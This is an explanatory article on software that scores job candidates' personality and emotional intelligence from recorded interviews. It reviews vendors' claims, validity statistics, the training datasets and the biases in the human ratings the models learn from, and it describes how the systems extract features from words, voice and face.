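# Automated assessment of personality and emotional intelligence from video and speech in hiring

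## What the systems do and what they claim to measure

Automated personality assessment in hiring uses software to score a job candidate's personality or emotional intelligence from a recorded interview. The recording usually comes from an asynchronous video interview (AVI), in which the candidate answers set questions with no interviewer present. The software measures features of the candidate's words, and in some products the voice and face, and a statistical model turns these measurements into scores. The scores may be labeled as personality traits such as conscientiousness, workplace skills such as teamwork, or emotional intelligence, a disputed term for skill with one's own and other people's emotions. Employers use the scores early in hiring to decide which candidates to consider further.

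The market for automated video interviews grew faster than the research on them. One vendor had conducted more than a million by mid-2019, according to *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), which found little existing evidence on whether scores from such interviews were dependable or accurate.

### From invitation to rejection

Suppose Maya is one of 800 people applying for a management traineeship. The employer has already decided which soft skills to assess and what counts as a good score. Greenhouse's *AI-recruiter who automatically determines candidate fit based on their personality*, a marketplace listing for the vendor Retorio, describes the usual start, in which the employer picks the skills it cares about and then asks every candidate the same questions. Hirevue, a large American vendor, tells buyers in its guide to its AI products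 that they, not Hirevue, set the score thresholds and the pass or fail criteria.

Candidates who receive a link to Hirevue's system first read a statement about how AI will evaluate their answers. They can refuse the AI evaluation, in which case a recruiter rates their answers by hand using the same scale.

Applicants answer questions that appear on a screen. In the study *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), 646 American adults applied for a fictitious traineeship this way. Two of the six questions were generic, such as "How would your best friend describe you?" The other four each targeted one trait, for example by asking how the person usually reacts when someone annoys them. Participants had one to two minutes per answer and a single take. The platform prompted them to say more if they stopped before 30 seconds and to finish if they passed 150 seconds. Commercial settings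 vary. Hirevue, for example, lets employers choose the preparation time and the number of attempts.

*HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by the company's own staff, explains that each trait or competency typically gets one interview question, so a whole score often depends on one answer. Its example question for dependability asks about a time when other priorities made it hard to keep a commitment.

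Once Maya submits her answers, the software transcribes them, scores each quality and ranks her against the other candidates for the recruiter. If the sound is too poor to transcribe, the system that Leutner and colleagues described withholds the score and flags the interview for a person to review. When Hirevue (2026) launched its newest product in June, it promised recruiters candidates "ranked-for-review" before any screening call.

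Vendors stress that a human makes the decision, but the scores can still determine which candidates a human sees. Hirevue calls its scores inputs to the employer's judgment, and PMaps advises buyers to treat AI scores as supporting evidence, not as automatic filters. If a recruiter has 800 recordings but only has time to watch the 40 with the highest scores, the candidate ranked 300th is rejected by someone who has never seen her. Hirevue's guide suggests that recruiters can go back to the original recording when a strong candidate scores unexpectedly low, but this helps only if someone already has a reason to think the candidate is strong.

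### Three products under one name

"AI interview" can mean software that scores personality, scores job competencies, or conducts the interview itself. Evidence about one kind often doesn't apply to the others.

Retorio sells personality scores. According to its undated white paper, more than 2,500 assessors rated people in short video clips on five traits, and the company trained a model to reproduce their ratings. Retorio then checked the model for group differences on a public collection of face photographs, so the model can evidently score personality from a face alone. Other companies analyze what candidates say. HR Avatar's *Personality Traits from Video Interviews* scores about 40 traits, including poise, timidity and good nature, by comparing the meaning of a candidate's words with statements from published personality questionnaires. According to SHRM's directory entry for Talent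 Select AI, *AI-Powered Candidate Analysis Platform*, the product provides a personality profile "from every candidate interview".

A competency is closer to the job, since it is something a person can be observed doing at work, such as solving problems or serving customers. Hirevue's scored interviews cover 19 competencies. The company states that its scoring models use only the transcript, not facial expression, body language or accent. It also sells scores for personality and emotional intelligence, but bases them on short computer games. Objections to inferring character from a face therefore apply to Retorio's product but not to Hirevue's scored interviews.

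Traits and competencies overlap in how these systems are described. In 2021 Leutner and colleagues listed dependability, composure and adaptability under "personality and work style", alongside personality traits. Sapia.ai, a vendor of text-chat interviews, now advertises that it measures skills, and its page *Ethical AI for hiring* rejects video and voice cues as sources of noise and bias. Its entry in a British government catalogue, Digital Marketplace's *Assessments (Smart Interviewer)*, offers to shortlist candidates automatically on "role suitability, behaviour traits, and competency". A buyer learns more by asking which human judgments the model learned to imitate than from the score's name.

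Unlike other assessment systems, an AI interviewer asks the questions. Hirevue's *AI Interviewer* drafts a script from the job description for the employer to edit and approve. It then talks with the candidate by voice, asks follow-up questions and checks each answer against a list of criteria for the role. The recruiter sees the resulting scores and decides who advances. This process doesn't require a personality score. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* suggests that AI may find the right applicants because it stays consistent across many conversations. That supports automating the questions, but it doesn't show whether software can detect conscientiousness in the answers.

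### The traits

Most personality scoring uses the Big Five, a model that psychologists derived from the adjectives people use to describe one another. Each trait is a scale, and most people score somewhere in the middle.

| Trait | What it covers | An example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness | Introduces herself to the whole team on the first morning |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respect, trust | Stays late to help a colleague who has fallen behind |
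| Conscientiousness | Organisation, responsibility, self-control | Delivers the report on the promised day without a reminder |
| Emotional stability | Calm under strain; the reverse of neuroticism | Keeps an even tone while a customer shouts |
| Openness | Curiosity, imagination, willingness to try new things | Tests an unfamiliar tool before anyone asks her to |

HEXACO, the main rival, has six traits. The added trait, honesty-humility, covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. *EMMR* (2026), a paper on a scoring method for AVIs, describes these qualities as particularly relevant to integrity at work. An employee high in honesty-humility, for example, tells the payroll office that it has overpaid her. HEXACO also defines two of the older traits differently. Its agreeableness is largely about patience and forgiveness, such as letting a colleague's rude email pass. Its emotionality covers anxiety,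 attachment and the need for support, such as ringing a friend for reassurance before a difficult meeting. Two vendors that both report "agreeableness" may therefore mean somewhat different things by it.

### Why employers want the scores, and why not from a questionnaire

A CV lists what people have done but shows little of how they behave at work. Hickman and colleagues studied personality partly because earlier research had linked it to performance in a wide range of jobs. Those links are modest. Leutner and colleagues reproduced figures from a 1999 study in which conscientiousness correlated between 0.08 and 0.23 with supervisors' ratings of performance, compared with 0.42 to 0.57 for cognitive ability. The case for measuring honesty-humility is narrower. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which HEXACO, which includes that trait, improved predictions of misconduct at work.

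Psychologists already measure these traits cheaply with self-report questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues used one with 100 statements, each answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When a job depends on the answers, any applicant can see which reply the employer would prefer to a statement like "I always finish what I start". Some will exaggerate more than others, so an employer who hires the top scorers may favour those who exaggerate most.

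Vendors offer the interview as a way round the faking that questionnaires allow. Faking an interview takes more work than ticking a box, but it is still possible. As Leutner and colleagues argued, an open question displays no answer options, so candidates cannot simply pick the most flattering one. They can still invent a story about making a great personal sacrifice to keep a promise. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports a study in which AI interviewing changed how candidates behaved, not always for the better, and could not detect when they exaggerated.

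### What a score has to show

Software can output a number called "conscientiousness" without measuring conscientiousness. Psychologists require several kinds of evidence before they trust such a score, and most of that evidence is reported as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The example below gives the software's score at hiring and the supervisor's rating a year later for five invented employees.

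| Employee | Software's score | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

Both columns average 3. Subtracting 3 from every number, multiplying the two results for each employee and adding up the products gives −2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. The squared differences from the average add up to 10 in each column, so r = 4 / √(10 × 10) = 0.4.

Squaring r gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the scores account for 16% of the variation in the ratings. The software usefully ranked the worst performer last, but it ranked the second-worst first. Five people are far too few for a real study, but a correlation of 0.4 means the same thing in a large one. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better worker about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

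Criterion validity is the correlation between scores and an outcome the employer cares about. Leutner and colleagues claimed values from 0.25 to 0.49 for HireVue's interviews in 2021, or about 6% to 24% of shared variance. The choice of outcome matters as much as the size of the correlation. The 0.49 came from a model for flight attendants, and the outcome was hiring decisions, not job performance.

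The scores must first be reliable. If employee A recorded a second interview a month later and dropped from 5 to 2, the software would be measuring the day, the question or the microphone. Researchers check for this with test–retest reliability, the correlation between scores from two occasions. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a similar failure in a related technology, automated CV scoring. In early 2026 the campaign group sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms. Each platform gave the identical CVs different scores, and on one the gap was wide enough to separate an interview from a rejection.

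A score must also measure the trait it is named after. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity means that it agrees much less with measures of different traits. HR Avatar's list of suggested questions shows why discriminant validity matters. It uses variants of one question, about a time the candidate set a high goal, to assess competence, complexity, dutifulness, forcefulness, responsibility, self-discipline and self-efficacy. Seven scores based on the same story could easily all reflect one general impression of the candidate.

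Vendors' headline figures mostly concern convergent validity, which here means agreement with human ratings. Hirevue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its competency scores and expert raters' scores for the same interviews, across 99,411 answers. That is substantial agreement, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right about the candidates. Retorio's claim of "90% accuracy" is much weaker than it sounds, because it means that the model's estimates differ from the human ratings by 10% on average, so a true 3 might come out as 2.7 or 3.3. If three people are rated 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, a program that ignores the video and always answers 3.0 is off by about 7% on average. It would count as 93% accurate by this standard, even though it can't tell the three people apart.

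Finally, the score should be free of measurement bias. If two candidates are equally conscientious but the software gives one a 4 and the other a 3 because of how members of their groups tend to speak, the tool is biased, even if it predicts well overall.

Few studies cover all of these tests. Hickman and colleagues examined reliability and both kinds of trait validity, and used students' academic results as an outcome. SIOP, the American professional body for workplace psychologists, notes in a summary that they did not test job performance or bias.

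### Who sells these tools, and how many employers use them

In mid-2026, HR Avatar and Talent Select AI were advertising personality profiles based on interview answers. Sapia.ai claims more than 10 million interviews, all by text. Hirevue claims more than 1,150 customers and 80 million video interviews over its history.

That last total is a poor measure of how much automated scoring was used. Fortune (2021) reported that in 2021 the company, which had interviewed 5.6 million people over the previous year, acknowledged that most customers did not use its AI-based assessments. Atlanta's school district had 50 recruiters score the recordings, and Target also relied on its own employees.

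More recent growth has been in AI interviewers. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (July 2026), from the American human-resources association SHRM, reports that adoption is fastest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where one campaign can draw thousands of applicants. An analyst quoted there estimates that 95% of buyers have never bought such a product.

Independent surveys suggest that employers use AI in selection less than the sales material implies. Among British employers of students and graduates, ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) found AI-only systems in 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests, while humans ran almost all in-person interviews. Of the employers, 62% expected to use AI in recruitment in future. ISE's definition of AI includes analysing video answers, but its published summary gives no separate figure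 for that. A 2024 survey by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, found that 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning, according to Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*.

Higher figures are widely cited but deserve little weight here. Privacy International repeats an estimate that 90% of employers use "some form of automated or algorithmic system" to rank or filter candidates, a phrase broad enough to include a keyword search. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) attributes its figure to "a new national survey of hiring managers". Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) reports that 77% of HR teams use AI at least weekly, but this could mean drafting job adverts, and Hirevue sells AI hiring tools. None of these surveys counts the employers that score personality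 from recorded interviews or the candidates they score.

Some candidates are never scored because they decline the interview. NACE's *AI in the Job Search* describes a spring 2026 survey in which more than 40% of students agreed that they had declined an AI-powered recorded video interview. Studies that compare the scores of people who finished the interview cannot detect how many others declined it.

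## The human ratings that the models learn to match

A scoring model cannot observe personality, so developers train it to match human ratings. They give it recordings of people, along with a number, called a label, that a human has assigned for each trait. The software adjusts its calculations until its own numbers come close to the labels. Developers then test it by comparing its output on new recordings with the labels for those recordings. If the raters mistook confidence for competence, a model that copies the mistake passes the test.

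Labels come mainly from questionnaires people fill in about themselves, ratings by trained observers who watch the recordings, or quick impressions from a crowd of strangers. The choice of source can affect how well models match the labels. In *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) collected both self-reports and observer ratings for 710 people who completed a mock asynchronous video interview (AVI), then trained models on the words, faces and voices in the recordings. On average across extraversion and conscientiousness, the models explained 32% of the variation in observer ratings but only 12% of the variation in self-reports.

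### Strangers' first impressions

Much of the research on scoring personality from video relies on ChaLearn First Impressions, a public dataset released in 2016. It contains 10,000 clips, each about 15 seconds long, of people speaking English to a camera in video blogs, not job interviews. Its organisers, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, cut the clips from more than 3,000 YouTube videos (*Explaining First Impressions*, 2018).

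About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied the labels. A worker watched two clips and chose which person seemed friendlier, more authentic, more organised, more comfortable and more imaginative. Each adjective stood for one of the Big Five traits. The worker also chose which of the two to invite for a job interview.

A statistical model then turned 321,684 such pairs into scores. It assumes that the chance of person A beating person B depends on the gap between their underlying scores, a and b:

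P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

When workers compare two people, equal scores give each person a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring person a 73% chance. Using comparisons avoids the problem of one worker's 4 being another worker's 3, but it cannot correct an impression that most workers share.

Researchers call the result "apparent personality". Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* that models trained on such labels predict the personality that observers attribute to someone, not the person's real one. The two can easily differ, because the same person can receive different labels in different clips. Escalante and colleagues show one YouTube user who scored 0.58 for conscientiousness in one video and 0.78 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. That 0.20 difference is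 large, since the typical clip was only about 0.13 from the average on that trait.

The five trait labels may also reflect how much the workers liked each person overall, rather than five distinct traits. Together, the trait labels explained 91% of the variation in the interview-invitation labels. The workers answered all six questions about the same pair of clips in one sitting, so a general liking for one of the two people could have driven every answer.

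The winner of a 2017 competition using this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.92, averaged across the traits. Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error, so it has the same weakness as Retorio's 90% figure. Giving every clip the average score would have earned 0.88, and one of the four valid entries did worse than that. The winner's average error was about 30% lower than the error from giving every clip the average score. When the organisers tested a version of the winning system on the simpler task of classifying clips as above or below average on a trait, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

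Even that result may overstate the system's performance. For 84% of the test clips, the training data included another clip from the same video, so the model had already processed the same person, often in the same setting. A fairer test would use only people who were not in the training data.

The labels also reflect the workers' prejudices. Black speakers' clips had a 44% chance of an above-average invitation score, compared with 54% for white speakers and 56% for Asian speakers. Pérez Principi and colleagues got their best results by giving their model estimates of each speaker's age, attractiveness and facial expression. A model can therefore improve its measured accuracy on this dataset by using a speaker's looks the way the workers did. Escalante and colleagues thought such models were mainly useful for understanding bias in human assessors, and warned against systems that would deny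 someone an interview because of their face.

Researchers still use ChaLearn to test the newest models. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI models on 1,104 of its clips. The models had to rate each person and answer questions about the behaviour in the clip, such as when an expression changed or which trait a gesture supported. A rating counted as correct if it agreed with the crowd's. In 51% of the cases where a model's rating was correct, the model failed the questions about behaviour. The figure was about 15% for the best commercial models.

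ChaLearn is a good resource for studying how strangers judge people on YouTube. But an employer needs to know how a candidate will behave over months at work, and the dataset contains no information about that.

### Why people and their observers disagree

Self-reports and ratings by trained observers are more serious attempts to measure personality, but they often disagree. Hickman and colleagues collected both for three groups of people who recorded mock interviews. Three to seven raters, trained for one to two hours in what the traits mean, rated each person. Their average scores correlated with self-reports at 0.33 for extraversion but only 0.09 for conscientiousness. At 0.09, the two measures share less than 1% of their variation, so people's self-reported conscientiousness was almost no help in predicting how raters would score them.

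The psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model helps to explain the gap. An observer can judge a trait correctly only if four things happen:

1. The person does something that expresses the trait.
2. The observer is in a position to see or hear it.
3. The observer notices it.
4. The observer interprets it correctly.

Suppose Maya, the applicant from the previous section, keeps meticulous records but gives a rambling answer about managing a project. Her record-keeping never appears on camera, so the raters cannot consider it. They may also treat the rambling as a sign of disorganisation when she is only nervous.

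Maya's own questionnaire answers can be wrong too, though for a different reason than observers' ratings. She knows her own worries and habits, including those nobody else sees, but she is also motivated to think well of herself. Hickman and colleagues therefore expected self-reports to be better for traits that are mostly internal, such as emotional stability, and observer ratings to be better for traits that people like to claim, such as conscientiousness.

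A much larger body of evidence shows how agreement between self-ratings and another person's ratings depends on the relationship between the two people. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies of 44,178 people whom someone else had rated. The table compares its correlations for a single rater with the results from mock interviews, where observers have an advantage because several raters' scores are averaged.

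| Trait | Interview raters in Hickman and colleagues | One stranger | One work colleague | One family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Family members agree with people's self-ratings far more than strangers do. Colleagues may see a person every day, but their level of agreement is closer to that of strangers than to that of family. Connelly and Ones concluded that intimacy improves agreement more than frequent contact does, probably because people reveal their worries and private interests mainly to those they trust. A longer interview might therefore improve an interviewer's ratings less than an employer would hope.

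Strangers agree with one another more than with the person they are rating. When they watched people on video with sound, the correlation between two strangers' ratings ranged from 0.28 for openness to 0.48 for extraversion. Some of this agreement reflects behaviour that both raters saw, but some may reflect shared stereotypes, as Connelly and Ones acknowledge, so high agreement does not prove that the raters are right.

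Averaging the ratings of more people reduces the effect of individual quirks. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.30, a typical value, three raters reach only 0.56, and it takes ten to pass 0.80. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the raters make. A model trained on the averages can therefore smooth out one rater's harshness but will learn a prejudice they all share.

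### Questions designed to reveal a trait

Zhang and colleagues released the AVI-Personality dataset in August 2026 because they objected to ChaLearn's casual videos, its single pair of adjectives for each trait and its untrained raters. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (2025), which describes a research competition using a collection of the same size, had made a similar complaint about data from social media.

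Zhang and colleagues recruited 793 people online and kept 646, after excluding those with corrupted audio, incomplete answers or signs of low effort. All were native English speakers living in the United States. The group included 309 men, 309 women and 28 non-binary people. About 72% were white and 11% Black. They averaged 37 years of age and 16 years of work experience, which is a lot of experience for applicants to a management traineeship. They were paid £10 for about an hour and were not competing for a real job, so they had less reason to exaggerate than real candidates.

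The questions were chosen using trait activation theory, which Robert Tett and Dawn Burnett set out in 2003. The theory holds that people show a trait in situations that are relevant to it. For example, a patient person and an irritable one may describe their career goals in much the same way, but their answers are more likely to differ when someone asks about a colleague who annoyed them.

Zhang and colleagues narrowed 86 common interview questions to 61. From these they chose two generic questions with help from four personality experts and from 17 recruiters, who reported how often they used each question. The two are the question about a best friend's description and one about strengths and weaknesses as an employee. The experts also chose four targeted questions from a pool of 25. Each asks candidates to recall a type of situation, say how they usually behave in it or how typical it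 is of them, and explain why.

Twelve raters supplied the personality labels after nine hours of training, and at least three of them rated each participant. They used a five-point scale that described the behaviour expected at each level. They judged all six HEXACO traits from the answers to the two generic questions, then the four targeted traits from the answers to the targeted questions. The table gives the results for the targeted traits. Differences in the raters' harshness count as error in the reliability figures.

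| Trait | Situation in the targeted question | Rater reliability, generic questions | Rater reliability, targeted questions | Agreement with self-report, targeted questions (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | A decision that could affect status or pay | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion | Joining a new team | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | Being annoyed by someone | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
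| Conscientiousness | Having disorganised work or a messy workspace | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Raters agreed with one another more on every trait when the question targeted that trait. They also agreed more with participants' self-reports on most traits, although the gain for extraversion was small, from 0.38 to 0.42. Some of the improvement may have come from raters watching four answers instead of two. Koutsoumpis and colleagues provide separate support for the theory, since their models explained more variation in a trait when people answered questions relevant to it.

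The figure for conscientiousness is well above the 0.09 that Hickman and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues' raters had much longer training and a more detailed scale, and their question asked directly about being disorganised. The question may matter, because in Hickman and colleagues' own data, agreement on conscientiousness was 0.15 in the group that answered a question written for that trait, compared with 0.07 and 0.04 in the other two groups. The other traits in that study showed no such consistent pattern.

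However, real applicants can guess which answer to a direct question the employer wants, as they can with a questionnaire. If the candidate's answer is mostly a spoken self-description, ratings based on it should agree more closely with a written self-description. That agreement may show that people describe themselves consistently, which is weaker support for the ratings than evidence that raters detected how people behave.

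### Recruiters agreed less than personality raters

Five professional recruiters watched all six answers and rated four competencies: integrity, collegiality, social versatility and willingness to develop. They also judged how well each participant would meet the requirements of the traineeship. At least two recruiters rated each participant.

The reliability of recruiters' competency ratings was only 0.32 to 0.46, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for the personality raters on targeted questions. Recruiters agreed more on the relative order of candidates, with values of 0.53 to 0.64 once differences in harshness were set aside. In this dataset, competencies gave a model a less dependable target than personality traits did, although they sound closer to the job.

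The recruiters also barely separated the competencies from one another. A statistical analysis found that all five ratings reflected a single underlying judgement, and the four competencies together explained 87% of the variation in the overall rating. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the competencies capture what recruiters look for. The same pattern would also appear if recruiters first decided whether they liked a candidate and then scored the competencies to match. A model trained on these labels could produce separate scores for integrity and collegiality without having learned much about how the two differ.

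### How the ratings varied with gender, age, education and ethnicity

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each set of ratings varied with the participants' backgrounds. They used partial eta squared, which measures the share of variation in a rating that is associated with one characteristic, after excluding the variation explained by the others. A value of 0.05 means about 5%. The measure shows how large a difference is but not which group scored higher.

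Gender had the largest effect, accounting for about 18% of the variation in observers' ratings of emotionality, which includes anxiety. It also accounted for 13% of the variation in self-reported emotionality. The gap in observers' ratings therefore does not prove bias, because the raters may have been picking up a difference that participants saw in themselves.

Education is more troubling because it explained about 5% of the variation in observers' ratings of conscientiousness from the generic questions, but essentially none of the variation in self-reported conscientiousness. Either educated people underrate their own conscientiousness, or raters took some sign of education, such as fluent speech, as evidence that someone was organised. The targeted questions removed most of this problem, since education had no significant effect on ratings of any of the four traits judged from them. But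 in the recruiters' ratings, education was linked to all five, most strongly to willingness to develop, where it explained nearly 6% of the variation. Gender was linked to four.

Age mattered most for self-reports, where it had a significant effect on all six traits and accounted for 9% of the variation in honesty-humility. Switching from observer ratings to self-reports would therefore replace some group differences with others.

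Ethnicity had a significant effect on only one rating, openness from the generic questions, at about 2%. This is mildly reassuring but far from conclusive, because the dataset included only 30 Asian and 46 Hispanic participants, and the analysis combined the smaller groups into one, which could hide opposite differences between them. The dataset also included no one who speaks English as a second language, so the result doesn't cover such candidates.

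### The case for measuring reputation

A model trained on observer ratings can at best reproduce the impression a person makes in a few minutes of video. Zhang and colleagues' raters scored honesty-humility in a way that correlated with self-reports at only 0.22, so a model that matched them exactly would have the same correlation. Calling that model's output "honesty" would be misleading, because it is closer to how honest the person seemed to three trained strangers.

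Defenders of observer ratings can reply that employers should want to measure reputation. The psychologist Robert Hogan distinguished identity, how people see themselves, from reputation, how others see them. A colleague who misses every deadline causes trouble even if she thinks of herself as dependable. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, pointed out that earlier conclusions about personality and job performance had relied almost entirely on self-reports. Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted job performance and academic achievement substantially better than self-ratings did, and added information that self-ratings lacked.

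Observers are often colleagues who have already watched the person work, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason their ratings predict performance better than self-ratings. In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality*, which used 291 raters of 97 people, even ratings from personal acquaintances who knew someone only outside work predicted performance better than the person's own ratings. This suggests that observers see something that people miss or won't admit about themselves.

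This is good evidence for asking people who know a candidate, as reference checks are supposed to do. It is weaker support for automated interviews, because acquaintances have seen the candidate over months or years, often when the candidate was not trying to impress them. Interview raters see the candidate only briefly, and the candidate knows they are being evaluated.

AVI-Personality offers a more direct comparison. Observers' personality ratings explained 18% to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' judgements, while self-reports explained only 3% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as support for the observer ratings. But the recruiters never saw the candidates at work. They watched the same videos as the observers, so a candidate's warm voice or easy manner could have impressed both groups. Ratings from the generic questions also predicted the recruiters' judgements about as well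 as ratings from the targeted ones, even though the targeted questions were better at revealing particular traits. A shared general impression would explain this at least as well as accurate trait measurement would.

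## What the software extracts from words, voice and face

Suppose Maya, the traineeship applicant, spends 90 seconds describing how she behaves when she joins a new team. A scoring model takes numbers as input, so the software must first take measurements from her recording. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a study of real applicants, lists three sources of data: what people say, how they say it (pitch, cadence and tone) and nonverbal behaviour such as facial expressions.

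### Words

The software first transcribes the answer. Transcription errors, which are more common for some groups of speakers than others, carry through to every later step.

The oldest way to analyse a transcript is to count words by category. A program such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has dictionaries for categories such as pronouns, social words and emotional words, and reports how often each category occurs. Anyone can check the counts, but the method ignores word order, so "I'm always late and never tidy" gets the same counts as "I'm never late and always tidy".

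Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes for each passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If Maya says she is "usually quiet for the first week", the embedding of her answer will be close to that of "I take a while to open up", though the two sentences share almost no words. The scoring model learns from rated answers which patterns in the numbers go with high or low ratings. The individual numbers have no meaning that a recruiter could check.

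A third option is to give a large language model the transcript and a definition of the trait, and ask it for a score. Researchers usually judge the results by their average squared error, which is the gap between the model's score and the human rating, squared and averaged over everyone. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with the AVI-Personality dataset, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, both now old, had average squared errors of 0.638 and 0.769 on a five-point scale. The best text model trained on the human ratings had an error of 0.125.

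That comparison probably makes the untrained models look worse than they are. A model that scores every candidate one point too high has a squared error of 1, even if it ranks them all correctly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion*, tested Qwen3-VL without training it on the ratings. Its squared error was eight times that of their own trained system, but its scores correlated with the ratings almost as well (0.55 compared with 0.60), so an employer who only wants a ranking would lose little by using it.

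The text given to a model may also contain more than the candidate's answer. The AVI Challenge, a research competition based on nearly the same set of interviews, lets entrants use each participant's age, gender, education and work experience, which it supplies. *Traits Run Deep* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which won the 2025 personality track, put all four into the prompt for its language model, along with a description of the task. These prompts cut the average squared error from 0.130 to 0.107 on 64 people, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personal details from that of the task description.

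A model given only personal details can do as well as one that analyses the interview. For the 2026 competition, *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested models that sorted people into three levels of cognitive ability. A model that used only personal attributes was right 58% of the time, while one that analysed the interviews was right 53% of the time. The difference amounts to three people out of 64, but the result gives no reason to think the interview model had detected ability.

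### Voice

Traditional voice analysis measures standard acoustic properties, including pitch, loudness, speaking rate, the number and length of pauses, and jitter, which is the slight irregularity between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next. The software takes these measurements many times a second and summarises them, for example as Maya's average pitch and how much it varied. A cold or a cheap microphone can change some of these measurements.

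Newer systems use speech models trained on large collections of recordings. These models turn speech into embeddings, as language models do for text. One such model, Emotion2Vec, was trained partly on emotional speech. Another, Whisper, is a speech recogniser, so its embeddings also carry information about which words were spoken. A good "voice-only" result from Whisper therefore doesn't prove that tone of voice reveals personality.

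Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned representations work better than the traditional measurements, but their results for one standard set of those measurements are too poor to support this. The model using that set had an average squared error of 5.3, while giving everyone a 3 on the five-point scale would produce an error of at most 4. Something evidently went wrong in fitting the model, so its result is weak evidence about how useful pitch and loudness are.

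### Face

For the face, software commonly tracks the angle of the head and the movements of facial muscles, which psychologists catalogue as action units. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips and action unit 6 raises the cheeks, and together they make a smile. Action units describe only movement, and whether a smile reveals happiness is disputed.

OpenFace, a widely used free program, estimates the strength of 17 action units in every frame. At 30 frames per second, it would produce about 46,000 numbers from Maya's answer. The simplest summary is an average and a measure of variation for each unit, but this loses the order of events, so a smile when greeting the camera counts the same as a smile while describing a colleague's failure.

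Zhang, Shan and colleagues tried to keep some of the timing:

1. The software finds moments when the picture changes most from one frame to the next. There were about four per video.
2. It takes seven frames around each of these moments and measures the action units.
3. GPT-4o, a language model, turns the measurements into a sentence about the movement, then merges the sentences into one description of the video.
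4. A second language model receives this description with the transcript and produces an embedding, which a simple formula converts into a score.

The facial evidence comes from about 29 frames, or roughly one second of a typical video. The method also depends on the language model describing only what the measurements contain. When the researchers gave the model single frames instead of seven, it often described movements for which there was no evidence.

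Other systems skip action units and compute an embedding directly from the image. Li, Luo and colleagues cropped the image to the face. In *Traits Run Deeper* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same team used the full image, so the input also included the room behind the candidate.

### Combining the channels

The easiest way to combine the three channels is to score each one separately and take a weighted average. If Maya scores 4 for her words, 3 for her voice and 2 for her face, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, her overall score is 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.5. Alternatively, the software can combine the measurements before scoring, so that the model can learn from combinations such as a confident statement in a hesitant voice.

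Combining measurements can make predictions less accurate when there are thousands of them and only 450 people to learn from, because some will match the ratings by chance. When Li, Luo and colleagues simply joined the text, voice and face features, the squared error was 0.207, nearly twice the 0.107 from text alone. They reduced it to 0.100 with a network that starts from the text and uses voice and face features according to how they relate to the text.

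*EMMR* (2026) converts cues from the voice and face into text before scoring. One AI model lists emotional cues in the video and another lists cues in the voice, each with the evidence for it, such as raised eyebrows or a rising tone. A third model removes duplicates and vague guesses like "might be nervous". The scoring model uses the remaining cues and the interview answers to give a score from 1 to 5, with reasons. None of these models was trained on the personality ratings.

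The voice cues were a weak point. The audio model labelled 30% of the answers sad and 14% contemptuous, although the speakers were mostly neutral. It apparently misclassified slow, low-pitched speech as negative emotion, and the scoring model probably then treated the sad label as a sign of low extraversion. The squared error for extraversion was 0.66 for answers labelled sad and 0.29 for those labelled neutral. A candidate with a naturally low, slow voice could therefore lose points without saying anything introverted.

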